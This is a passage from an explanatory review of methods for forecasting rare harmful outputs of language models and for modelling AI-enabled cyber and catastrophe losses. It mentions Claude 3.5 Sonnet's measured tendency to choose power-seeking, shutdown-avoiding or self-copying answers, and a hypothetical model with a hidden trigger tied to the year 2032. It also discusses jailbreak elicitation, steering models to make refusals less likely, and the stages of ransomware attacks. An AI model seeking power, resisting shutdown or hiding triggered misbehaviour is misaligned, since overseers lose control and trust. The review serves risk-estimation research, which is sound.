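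The team also tried a setting without attackers. It generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The line's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, and the bell curve's by 12. The line's advantage was smaller when no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The errors were then 14 points for the line and 18 for the bell curve.

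All of these forecasts span at most three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 queries to 90,000. A forecast from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion would span six. In the invented example, extending the line that far predicts a query that works 87% of the time, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight over that range. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to such scales. They did not test this because checking the forecast would require generating millions or billions of queries.

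### Making rare outputs common

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. This measure would miss answers that give the same instructions in other words. Sampling whole answers would catch them but take much more computation. In a smaller check of this kind, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. In three quarters of cases, its forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

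In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Rico Angell and colleagues present a way to measure the probability of a harmful answer to a single query with less computation. To show how much a single answer can miss, they first gave five small models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, meaning a trick to get round the safeguards. When they took only the most likely answer, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

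To avoid taking 10,000 samples, the team used importance sampling, an old technique for estimating the chance of rare events. It makes the event artificially common and then corrects for having done so. The team created an unsafe version of each model by steering it, which means adding a fixed pattern to the numbers inside the network as it writes, in this case a pattern that makes refusals less likely. It sampled *k* answers from the unsafe version and gave each harmful one a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one:

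$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here *h* is 1 if another AI model judges the answer *x*ᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the unsafe version half the time. Of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, and their average weight is 1/5,000. These weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, the original model's true rate. If we instead sampled 500 answers from the original model, we would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

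The technique works badly if the unsafe version writes very differently from the original, because a few answers with very large weights then dominate the estimate. The team therefore blended the two models, or had the unsafe one write the opening words and the original write the rest, and searched for the combination that gave the most stable estimates. These estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The technique requires access to the model's parameters, and its accuracy depends on the AI judge.

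Because their estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could also test how much wording matters. They had another model rewrite each request 25 times, the way different users might phrase it, without trying to trick the target model. The probability of a harmful answer often differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of answering harmfully. For the worst of the 25 rewrites, which asked for the "leading method" of encouraging such stances, the chance was 28%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when users ask the same question in other words.

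The team then used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. However, this was an easy test because the larger group was only a little over twice the size of the smaller one, and the split was random, so nearly every request in the larger group was closely related to some in the smaller one.

Pernice and Aranguri reported a larger saving in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (May 2026). (A rollout is one sampled answer.) They also start from an unsafe version of the model, but they blend it with the original and measure how the rate of harmful answers falls as the original's share increases. In an invented example, the blended model complies with a request 10% of the time when the original makes up 50% of the blend, 3.2% at 60% and 1% at 70%. On a logarithmic scale, these points lie on a straight line, and extending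 it to 100%, the original model, gives a rate of about 0.03%. A hundred samples per blend may be enough to draw the line, whereas measuring a rate of 0.03% directly takes many thousands.

Pernice and Aranguri tested something narrower than their title suggests. They took requests to which the model Qwen 3 4B had given no harmful answer in 100 attempts, and tried to tell which would get one within 100,000 attempts. Their method sorted these requests as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts. This helps in deciding which requests deserve attention, but a method can rank requests well and still misestimate how often each one gets a harmful answer. They also report that their method beat importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling drew from the fully unsafe model, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues used to steady their estimates,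 so the comparison may overstate the new method's advantage.

A reader commenting on the post pointed out a weakness in any method that relies on an unsafe substitute. Suppose the model under test calls a user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and a "numbskull" once in a million, while the unsafe substitute says "numbskull" all the time and almost never "buffoon". Extrapolating from the blends would find only the rarer insult and put the rate of insults at one in a million, about a tenth of the true rate. Importance sampling has a similar problem with small samples, which would probably contain no "buffoon". Both methods work best when the model and its substitute fail in the same way.

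### When the test misses a kind of query

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors in Jones and colleagues' extrapolation come from. Part of the error is noise, which remains even if a developer measures every test query perfectly, and it usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the top score in a test of 1,000 queries as belonging to the worst query in about 1,000. By luck, that query might really be the worst in 500 or the worst in 5,000, and the average on a logarithmic scale is about the worst in 1,800. The method therefore tends to treat the top score as more common than it is. Scores then seem to rise too fast as queries get rarer, so the extrapolated line overshoots. Jones and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since only a third of their forecasts were too low.

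The tail may also bend away from a straight line, which can push the error in either direction. The most worrying error is a forecast that is too low, possibly by a lot, because the test happened to lack a rare, failure-prone kind of query that appears in deployment. Suppose that in the invented example, one query in 20,000 comes in an unusual format that gets a harmful answer 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 5% chance of including one. The 100,000 queries after release will include about five, and the model will give about 4.5 harmful answers to them. The straight-line forecast was about 0.6 harmful answers in total, with the worst query getting a harmful answer 10% of the time. The test results would not have revealed the problem, because the ten highest scores all came from ordinary queries.

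This also happens with real queries. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word when given real chatbot messages that a public dataset marks as toxic. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 messages to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only eight times the size of the first. An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes over-prediction as typical and as the safer kind of error. Given the later results, a developer should not rely on over-prediction to provide a safety margin.

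The method's central weakness for a deployed system is that, of the choices that define a worst case, it varies only the scale of use. It assumes that the model, its users and its surroundings stay as they were during the test. After release, a company may connect the chatbot to its email, or someone may publish a new jailbreak that thousands of people copy. Either change can create a kind of query that did not exist when the developer chose the test set, so a larger test at that time would not have helped. The method also treats each query as an independent draw, although attackers learn from what fails. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such changes.

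Checking that new queries broadly resemble the test queries doesn't solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of queries can be nearly identical by standard measures of overall similarity and still have worst cases that differ by any amount, provided the deployment is large enough. This can happen because these measures depend mainly on common queries, and a single query in a million may determine the worst case.

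Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure after release and updating the forecast with real queries. This would help with gradual changes, but a new kind of query enters the data only when somebody sends it, and by then the model may already have answered it.

Schwarzer and Niekum proposed changing the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, and trained the model to reduce the gap between the forecast from the test and the worst scores in the deployment. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the queries, so a test of 44 queries usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 for passwords the model had not seen in training, and also made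 leaks far rarer. On the toxic messages, a gentler form of training cut the squared error by a factor of about three.

The training was tested on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and it still requires examples of the rare queries. It worked about as well when the tests used only the mildest kind of prompt and the deployments used the other kinds, but only because those other kinds could be sampled in advance. A developer cannot sample prompts from a use that nobody has invented yet.

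### Reading probabilities from the network's internals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, wants to estimate the chance of a catastrophic output without having to find a query that causes one. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A developer testing it today could run an enormous number of ordinary queries and see nothing wrong. But the condition must be somewhere in the network, so a method that analysed the network itself might find it.

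ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simplified example. Suppose an analysis of a model shows that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three occurring together is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling whole outcomes would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three conditions separately would take only about three million. The second method needs fewer samples because it uses knowledge of how the conditions combine, but it is accurate only if they really are independent. If the other two conditions usually occur when one does, the true probability could be close to one in a million.

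ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a method that ARC hopes to use on real networks. The method starts with a probability distribution over possible inputs, approximates the distribution of the numbers in the first layer, uses that to approximate the next, and continues to the output. A second network, called a "catastrophe detector", judges whether the output would cause large-scale harm. The last approximation gives an estimate of the probability that the detector fires.

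This approach still requires specifying which inputs to consider, but it could allow a much broader choice, including inputs so unlikely that no sample would contain them. It also requires a detector that catches catastrophes and rarely flags useful work. ARC says it does not yet know how to build one.

In the first experiments with language models, importance sampling was more accurate than methods based on the models' internals. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often small models with one, two or four layers would choose a particular next word or word fragment. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could use only about as much computing as 65,000 runs of the model (ARC, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*). Importance sampling searched for inputs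 that made the chosen output more likely and then corrected for the search. The internal methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal numbers and extended it into the tail. The best of these was still clearly more accurate than plain sampling.

ARC kept working on model internals because a search for inputs that cause harmful output can fail completely. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input with a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. A search could fail for the same reason on a model that produces harmful output only when it receives a well-hidden signal.

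Progress since then has been only on untrained networks. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported estimates for simple networks with random weights. The method calculates averages, variances and more complex correlations for each layer from those of the layer before, without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as 10,000 samples would take, it could sometimes estimate a probability of one in a million to within 30%, whereas the samples would almost certainly have contained no such event.

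These calculations do not yet work on any trained model, including the small ones from 2024, because they don't capture the structure that training creates. Even for random networks, they break down as the number of layers grows. In June, ARC announced a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, starting with networks of eight hidden layers.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's returning executive director gives the group about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The riskier of its two main bets is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network was, which the director thinks is less likely than not. If the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance this will be clear within 6 to 12 months. For now, developers have to estimate rare failures in real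 models by sampling and extrapolation.

### What a count leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of harmful outputs would predict only how often they occur, not how severe they are. To measure frequency, researchers have to classify answers as harmful or harmless, and their criteria have differed widely. Jones and colleagues looked for a particular dangerous sentence, and Schwarzer and Niekum looked for an offensive first word. Angell and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if an AI judge gave it at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of these criteria measures whether anyone was hurt, or how badly.

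The same number of harmful answers can cause very different losses. If each of the chatbot's 100 harmful answers in a billion costs somebody 1,000 dollars, the total loss is 100,000 dollars. If 99 do nothing and one helps an attacker cause 5 billion dollars of damage, the total loss is 5 billion dollars. A model that produces fewer harmful answers than another could therefore easily be more dangerous. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst outcomes, requires a loss for each outcome, so it cannot be calculated from these counts alone.

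The loss also depends on facts that no test of the model can reveal. The same instructions may go to a novelist, to someone who could have found them in a library, or to someone who lacked only that step. It also matters whether 100 answers go to 100 curious people or to one persistent attacker. When the model is an agent, its harmful output may be a payment or a deleted file, and the damage then depends on whether anyone can reverse it. Estimating the loss from a forecast of 100 harmful answers therefore requires the same facts about attackers and their chances of success that OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss lacked.

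## From AI capability to yearly losses: SaferAI's cyberattack models

Turning a model's test results into an estimate of losses takes four more numbers: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how often an attempt succeeds and how much a success costs the victim. In December 2025 SaferAI published models of nine kinds of cyberattack that supply all four. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply them to get an expected loss for the year:

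$$\text{yearly loss} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

In an invented example, 20 criminal gangs each attempt 50 attacks a year. If 2% of the attempts succeed and each success causes $1 million of damage, the expected yearly loss is $20 million. If AI raises every factor by half, 30 gangs make 75 attempts each, 3% succeed, and each success causes $1.5 million of damage. The expected loss is then about $101 million, roughly five times as much. Murray and colleagues criticise the usual practice of testing one dangerous capability at a time partly because it misses combined effects like this.

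The formula also separates different kinds of uplift. In the invented case, the number of attacks rises by a factor of 2.25 and the success rate by a factor of 1.5. An AI that let five times as many gangs launch attacks, without making anyone a better hacker, would do about as much damage but call for different defences.

### A year without AI

Each of the nine scenarios combines an attacker, a target and a method. At one end, an amateur with no more than $1,000 to spend alters the bank details on a company's invoices. At the other, a leading state's best hackers steal missile designs from a defence contractor. The other seven are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, floods of traffic that knock a bank offline, ransomware attacks on small and on large companies, and sabotage of small and of large electricity networks. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

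The team first estimated each loss in a world where attackers get no real help from AI. Its worked example is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. The team used press reports, government data and security companies' surveys to estimate that ten gangs of about ten people each make 200 attempts a year.

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, SaferAI divided it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. In its model, a gang gets into the network 60% of the time, runs its own code there 50% of the time, gains an administrator's powers 70% of the time and spreads to other machines 65% of the time. Later steps, such as collecting the data and encrypting the files, are easier. Every step has to succeed, so the team multiplied the chances and got 6.4%.

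A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million on average. Recovery accounts for $650,000. The rest is ransom, which 30% of victims pay, at an average of $550,000. The expected loss is therefore 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or $102 million a year.

Murray and colleagues checked this against what is known about the criminals' income. Their figures imply that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransom. If all these criminals earned at that rate, they would collect about $600 million in total. That is reasonably close to the $813 million that Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, counted for 2024. The check is useful but covers only ransom, which is a fifth of the damage in the model. The recovery cost comes mainly from a survey that asked companies about their *most significant* attack, so it is probably too high for a typical attack.

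### From a test score to a factor

To add AI to its models, the team needed a measure of AI capability that it could connect to each factor. It considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI to mark the answers. It kept Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) covers 25 real software systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. An AI agent has to find, exploit or repair a flaw.

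The team linked each factor to one of the two benchmarks: BountyBench for the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the early steps of the attack, and Cybench for the spread to other machines, the encryption, the ransom and the cost of recovery. Some of these links are weak. The team used Cybench for the size of the ransom because it includes cryptography puzzles, and good encryption might strengthen a gang's bargaining position. Murray and colleagues themselves doubt that either benchmark has much to do with what victims pay.

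The team then asked cybersecurity experts to estimate, for example, the gang's chance of getting into the network if an AI could solve every task up to a given one. For each answer, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to give 50 such answers. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They answered once, discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and then answered again.

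This took so much of the experts' time that the team did it only for the ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, the team simulated five experts by instructing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as different security specialists. One human expert checked the simulated experts' answers for implausible values.

A Bayesian network connects all the estimates. It is a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the second one's probabilities depend on the first. The benchmark scores are at the top, with arrows to the number of gangs, the attempts, the damage and the steps of the attack. Each step also depends on the success of the one before it. If *B* is the relevant benchmark score and *s*ᵢ is success at step *i*, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

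$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

Anyone who enters a new score at the top gets a new loss at the bottom without consulting the experts again.

Because the experts gave ranges, the team combined them by Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing random values many times and looking at the spread of the results. For each draw, the program picks one expert at random, takes a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Using a single expert per draw affects the result. Suppose one expert expects 10 gangs with a 1% success rate, another expects 50 gangs with a 5% success rate, and both expect 100 attempts per gang each year. The first expects 10 successful attacks a year and the second 250, an average of 130. Averaging their estimates factor by factor would instead give 30 gangs with a 3% success rate, or 90 successful attacks a year.

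Entering a score in the network requires identifying the hardest task an AI can solve, which is difficult because AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best agent on BountyBench had found five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st when Murray and colleagues ordered the 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the team treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect, and it is hard to say whether it makes the estimate too high or too low.

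### Agreement on chances, disagreement on quantities

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the tasks got harder. The gap between the two is partly due to arithmetic, since a probability can't exceed 100% but a number of gangs has no obvious limit. But the experts also disagreed on substance. Some expected AI to bring in new gangs. Others replied that the main barrier to entry isn't technical, and gave the example of LockBit, a ransomware group that asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. On ransoms, some argued that a victim can pay only what it can afford, and others that a gang threatening to harm hospital patients could demand far more.

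The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38. One expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

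The simulated experts stayed within 6% of the humans' probabilities on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, these gaps compound, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, although they had been told that it could do everything the weaker one could.

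AI systems from late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for the amateur invoice fraud, where the simulated experts thought AI would help attackers research victims and write convincing emails. The expected loss fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies.

Those two decreases are probably artefacts, at least in part. The simulated experts did argue that the AI tools of the time would get in a skilled hacker's way. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose mean is

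$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. With a range of 1 to 100 and a most likely value of 10, the mean is 23.5. If the range narrows to 5 to 15, the mean drops to 10, although nobody has changed their best guess. The same effect may have hidden some of the uplift in the other scenarios.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, raise a more basic worry about simulated experts. They are built on the same kind of system whose danger they are estimating, so their errors may be hard to detect without outside data. (Several SaferAI researchers are among the paper's co-authors.)

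### The size and spread of the losses

Murray and colleagues report the results of 100,000 draws from the simulated experts' ranges for ransomware against small companies. They assume the AI of late 2025 in the first five rows below, and an AI that has mastered both benchmarks in the last row.

| | 5th percentile | Most common value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per gang | 71 | 215 | 588 |
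| Chance of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.8 million |
| Yearly loss | $9 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Yearly loss, both benchmarks mastered | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The 95th percentile of the yearly loss is about 200 times the 5th. The chance of success has the widest range of the four factors, varying by a factor of 34. Its range is wide despite the close agreement on probabilities because it multiplies the probabilities of many steps, so moderate uncertainty about each one compounds. Across the nine scenarios, the team found that no single factor accounts for most of the spread.

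The human experts' distribution for the same scenario is even more lopsided. Its mean lies above the range that contains the middle half of the draws, because a minority of very high draws pulls it up. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are better suited to comparisons, such as finding which step of an attack benefits most from AI.

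### What the upper end represents

Each draw produces an *expected* yearly loss, which is an average over all the ways the year could go. The spread of the draws shows how unsure the experts are about that average. 5% of the draws put the average above $1.75 billion, which is different from a 5% chance of losing that much next year.

The invented case with 20 gangs, which has about 20 successful attacks a year at an average of $1 million each, illustrates the difference. Suppose 999 in 1,000 successful attacks cost about $0.5 million, and one in 1,000 spreads out of control and costs $500 million. The average is still $1 million and the expected yearly loss is still $20 million. But in about 98 years out of 100 the actual loss is around $10 million, and in the other two it is around $510 million. If every expert knew all this, they would agree exactly on the expected loss. SaferAI's method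 would then show no spread, and the upper end of its distribution would be $20 million even though a loss of half a billion dollars in one year is possible.

The reverse can happen too. Experts who disagree about the number of gangs will produce a wide distribution even if no attack can cost more than $2 million. The table looks rather like this, because its damage figures stay fairly modest and the losses in the billions come from many more gangs making many more successful attacks of ordinary size.

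*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of claims that such models could support. The first is 90% confidence that *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion, which is the kind of result the sampling produces. The second is a probability that annual damage will exceed some amount. The second is closer to what an insurer or a government wants to know about a worst case, and it requires modeling how losses vary from year to year as well as what experts believe.

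The team lists this among its limitations. Damage per attack probably has a fat tail, experts find extreme events hard to judge by intuition, and a separate model of the tail would probably work better. The distribution used for quantities adds to the problem because it has a fixed maximum, which the team fitted to the experts' ranges to exclude impossible results. If cyber losses follow a power law, as some estimates suggest, that maximum excludes the events that matter most. The models also count only money, so for a ransomware attack that closes a hospital, they include the ransom and recovery costs but not any deaths.

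The formula works especially poorly for attacks that don't happen yet. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. The baseline number of such attackers is zero, so multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. The team would have to choose an absolute number without any past attacks to base it on. The models also omit scenarios nobody has thought of.

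Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, conclude that many current risk models may in effect be lower bounds, because they cover only part of what could go wrong. This makes them less suitable for setting safety limits, which requires an upper bound or a worst case. That conclusion is fair for the total risk from AI, but SaferAI also makes assumptions that raise the estimate for each scenario: every attacker uses AI fully, safeguards don't stop them, and defenders don't improve. The estimate for a single scenario could therefore be too high or too low.

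### When the benchmark runs out

SaferAI's "state of the art" was 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The Cybench figure was soon out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task they were tested on, according to *Section 3*, a set of notes on the cyber chapter of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. Anthropic used 35 of the 40 tasks and no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the strongest models.

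BountyBench appears to have no comparably recent public score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* results collection covers ten AI agents but has results for only 28% of the possible agent-task combinations. The 12.5% figure was already old when SaferAI used it. Murray and colleagues warned that missing results for newer models probably led them to underestimate what AI could do.

The network has no setting beyond a saturated benchmark, so it estimates the same yearly loss for an AI that can only just solve the hardest task as for one that could break into almost anything. The top setting for Cybench is the 38th of 42 tasks in the team's ranking, so the estimate stops changing a little before the benchmark is saturated.

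Entering the latest public scores today would produce a loss estimate that matches no existing AI system. The Cybench score would be at the top of its scale, which would raise the estimates for spreading through a network, encrypting files and the cost of recovery. BountyBench would still be at 12.5%, so the estimates for the number of gangs, their attempts and their chance of breaking in would stay at 2025 levels.

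Capability has meanwhile kept growing. The AI Security Institute measures the hacking tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from about eight months to 4.7, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends and saturated the institute's tests.

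Replacements exist, but they may also saturate quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a new benchmark from the testing company Irregular, which checks whether a model can perform tasks such as reaching a restricted network. Vals AI's CyberBench, which is unrelated to Cybench, includes a test of whether a model can repair flaws in real software. Axios also cites a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to stay hard for years are saturated within months. SaferAI would have to question its experts again for each new benchmark, which takes weeks or months. In the meantime, a result from a saturated indicator is best read as the loss from an AI *at least* this capable.

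Harder puzzles alone would not be enough. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include defenders who fight back. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues more generally that no single benchmark can determine whether a model is too dangerous. It also uses a Bayesian network, but its network combines several kinds of evidence and, as Jackson and colleagues explain, includes the defences.

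There is some evidence that a high benchmark score does not quickly or automatically lead to large losses. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and no catastrophe followed its release. But a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence about rare disasters, and attackers may not have had the unrestricted access that SaferAI assumes.

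### Would a direct forecast do better?

In an online discussion of the models, one critic asked whether using them is better than describing a new AI model to cybersecurity experts and asking how much yearly damage they expect. Experts who answer directly can consider anything they think matters, including factors the formula leaves out.

SaferAI's researchers replied that their experts found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that it was easier to reach agreement on them. They cited three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question into parts gave better estimates, but conceded that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model. They also wanted to know where the risk comes from, which a single forecast would not show.

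The critic thought easier agreement was a bad reason to split the forecast into parts. If experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and that disagreement doesn't show in the model because the organisers chose its structure. The researchers answered that experts who forecast a total may be picturing different attacks without realising it, whereas narrow questions make them discuss the same one. I think both points are right but concern different sources of error. The researchers would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct forecasts to correct the detailed ones, but lack of time and the cost of paying experts have so far prevented it.

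The critic's other objection was that the factors affect each other. In the invented case, if AI raises the success rate from 2% to 3%, the formula gives a loss of $30 million. But if the higher profits attract ten more gangs, the loss is $45 million. If the victims then spend more on security and the success rate falls to 1%, the loss is $15 million, less than before AI arrived. Experts can allow for some of this when they estimate the number of gangs, but the network doesn't adjust that number when profits or defenses change. One attack can also make the next one cheaper. RAND observed one AI model save time and money by using the progress that a different model had already made inside a target system.

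The researchers accepted that the lack of such feedback is probably the models' biggest weakness, but doubted that experts making a direct forecast would handle it any better. They could add links between the factors, but experts would have to estimate another number for each link, perhaps badly. Jackson and colleagues count 10 possible links among five factors and 45 among ten.

Leaving out the links between steps matters most in the tail. Suppose two steps of an attack each have either a 20% or an 80% chance of success, depending on how capable AI turns out to be. If those chances are independent, attackers have a 64% chance of completing both steps in a quarter of possible futures. If an AI that is good at one step is also good at the other, they have that chance in half. Jackson and colleagues expect hacking skills to be correlated in this way. SaferAI's method captures part of the effect,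 because the same benchmark informs several steps and each draw uses a single expert's estimates.

Ransomware losses recur every year, so it should be possible to compare the two approaches' estimates with actual losses. The comparison would test the estimates for ordinary years, but perhaps be of little use for the worst ones. Measuring uplift this way will also get harder, as Jackson and colleagues point out, because attackers increasingly use AI and there will soon be no recent attacks without it to serve as a baseline.

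### Severity bands

The risk assessment framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, which asks for broad bands instead of precise figures, handles rare disasters differently. It has a scale of severity that runs from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a separate scale of likelihood. Murray and colleagues summarise its suggested calculation in their methodology paper:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

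If an assessor puts these at 50%, 10% and 1%, the chance of the harmful scenario is 1 in 2,000. The assessor records the band that contains this figure and the band for severity, which together give one of ten levels of risk.

The invented ransomware case would get two entries under this approach, whereas an expected loss of $20 million combines them. If each severity band covers a factor of ten, the ordinary year, with a loss of about $10 million, goes in one band, and the $510 million year goes in a higher one with a likelihood of about 2%. However, the bands are less precise than SaferAI's formula. If AI raised the success rate from 2% to 3%, the ordinary year's loss would rise to about $15 million. SaferAI's formula would show a 50% increase, while the assessor would record no change in severity because the loss would stay in the same band.

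Bands are therefore better for keeping a worst case in view, and the formula is better for measuring how much a new AI model adds to a familiar crime. Neither supplies the missing evidence. An assessor can rate a harm's severity as "globally catastrophic" but has no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate its likelihood.

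## Estimating catastrophes that have never happened: the terrorism insurance exercise

The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and afterwards American insurers began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and terrorism had produced too few claims to do this. In 2002 Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to share the largest losses. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the department has described a hypothetical attack every year since 2017 and required insurers to estimate what it would cost them.

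People who assess AI risks also lack past catastrophes to learn from. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar exercise for AI. It would add an estimate of how likely each catastrophe is, which the Treasury does not request.

### One invented attack a year

The exercise is part of a yearly survey called the data call. In 2024 the scenario was a car bomb in Atlanta that scattered radioactive caesium. The Treasury specified the street corner, the time (11 a.m. on a Tuesday), the amounts of explosive and caesium, and a wind that carried the contamination about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Each insurer worked out which of its policies covered property or workers in that area. It then estimated the cost of the damage, the lost business and the workers' medical care, and how much of the total would be paid by the insurer itself, its reinsurers (companies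 that insure insurers) and the government.

These are the totals of the answers in the 2026 report and in the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024).

| Data call | Place | Insured loss | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Las Vegas | $4.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | Atlanta | $10.1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 2025 | Newark | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |
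| 2026 | Ashburn, Virginia | $14.6 billion | $4.8 billion |

The totals omit lawsuits, which made up 12% of insured losses from the 2001 attacks, and small insurers. They also count only insured losses, and many property policies exclude radioactive contamination, so an Atlanta office block could become unusable and add nothing to the $10.1 billion.

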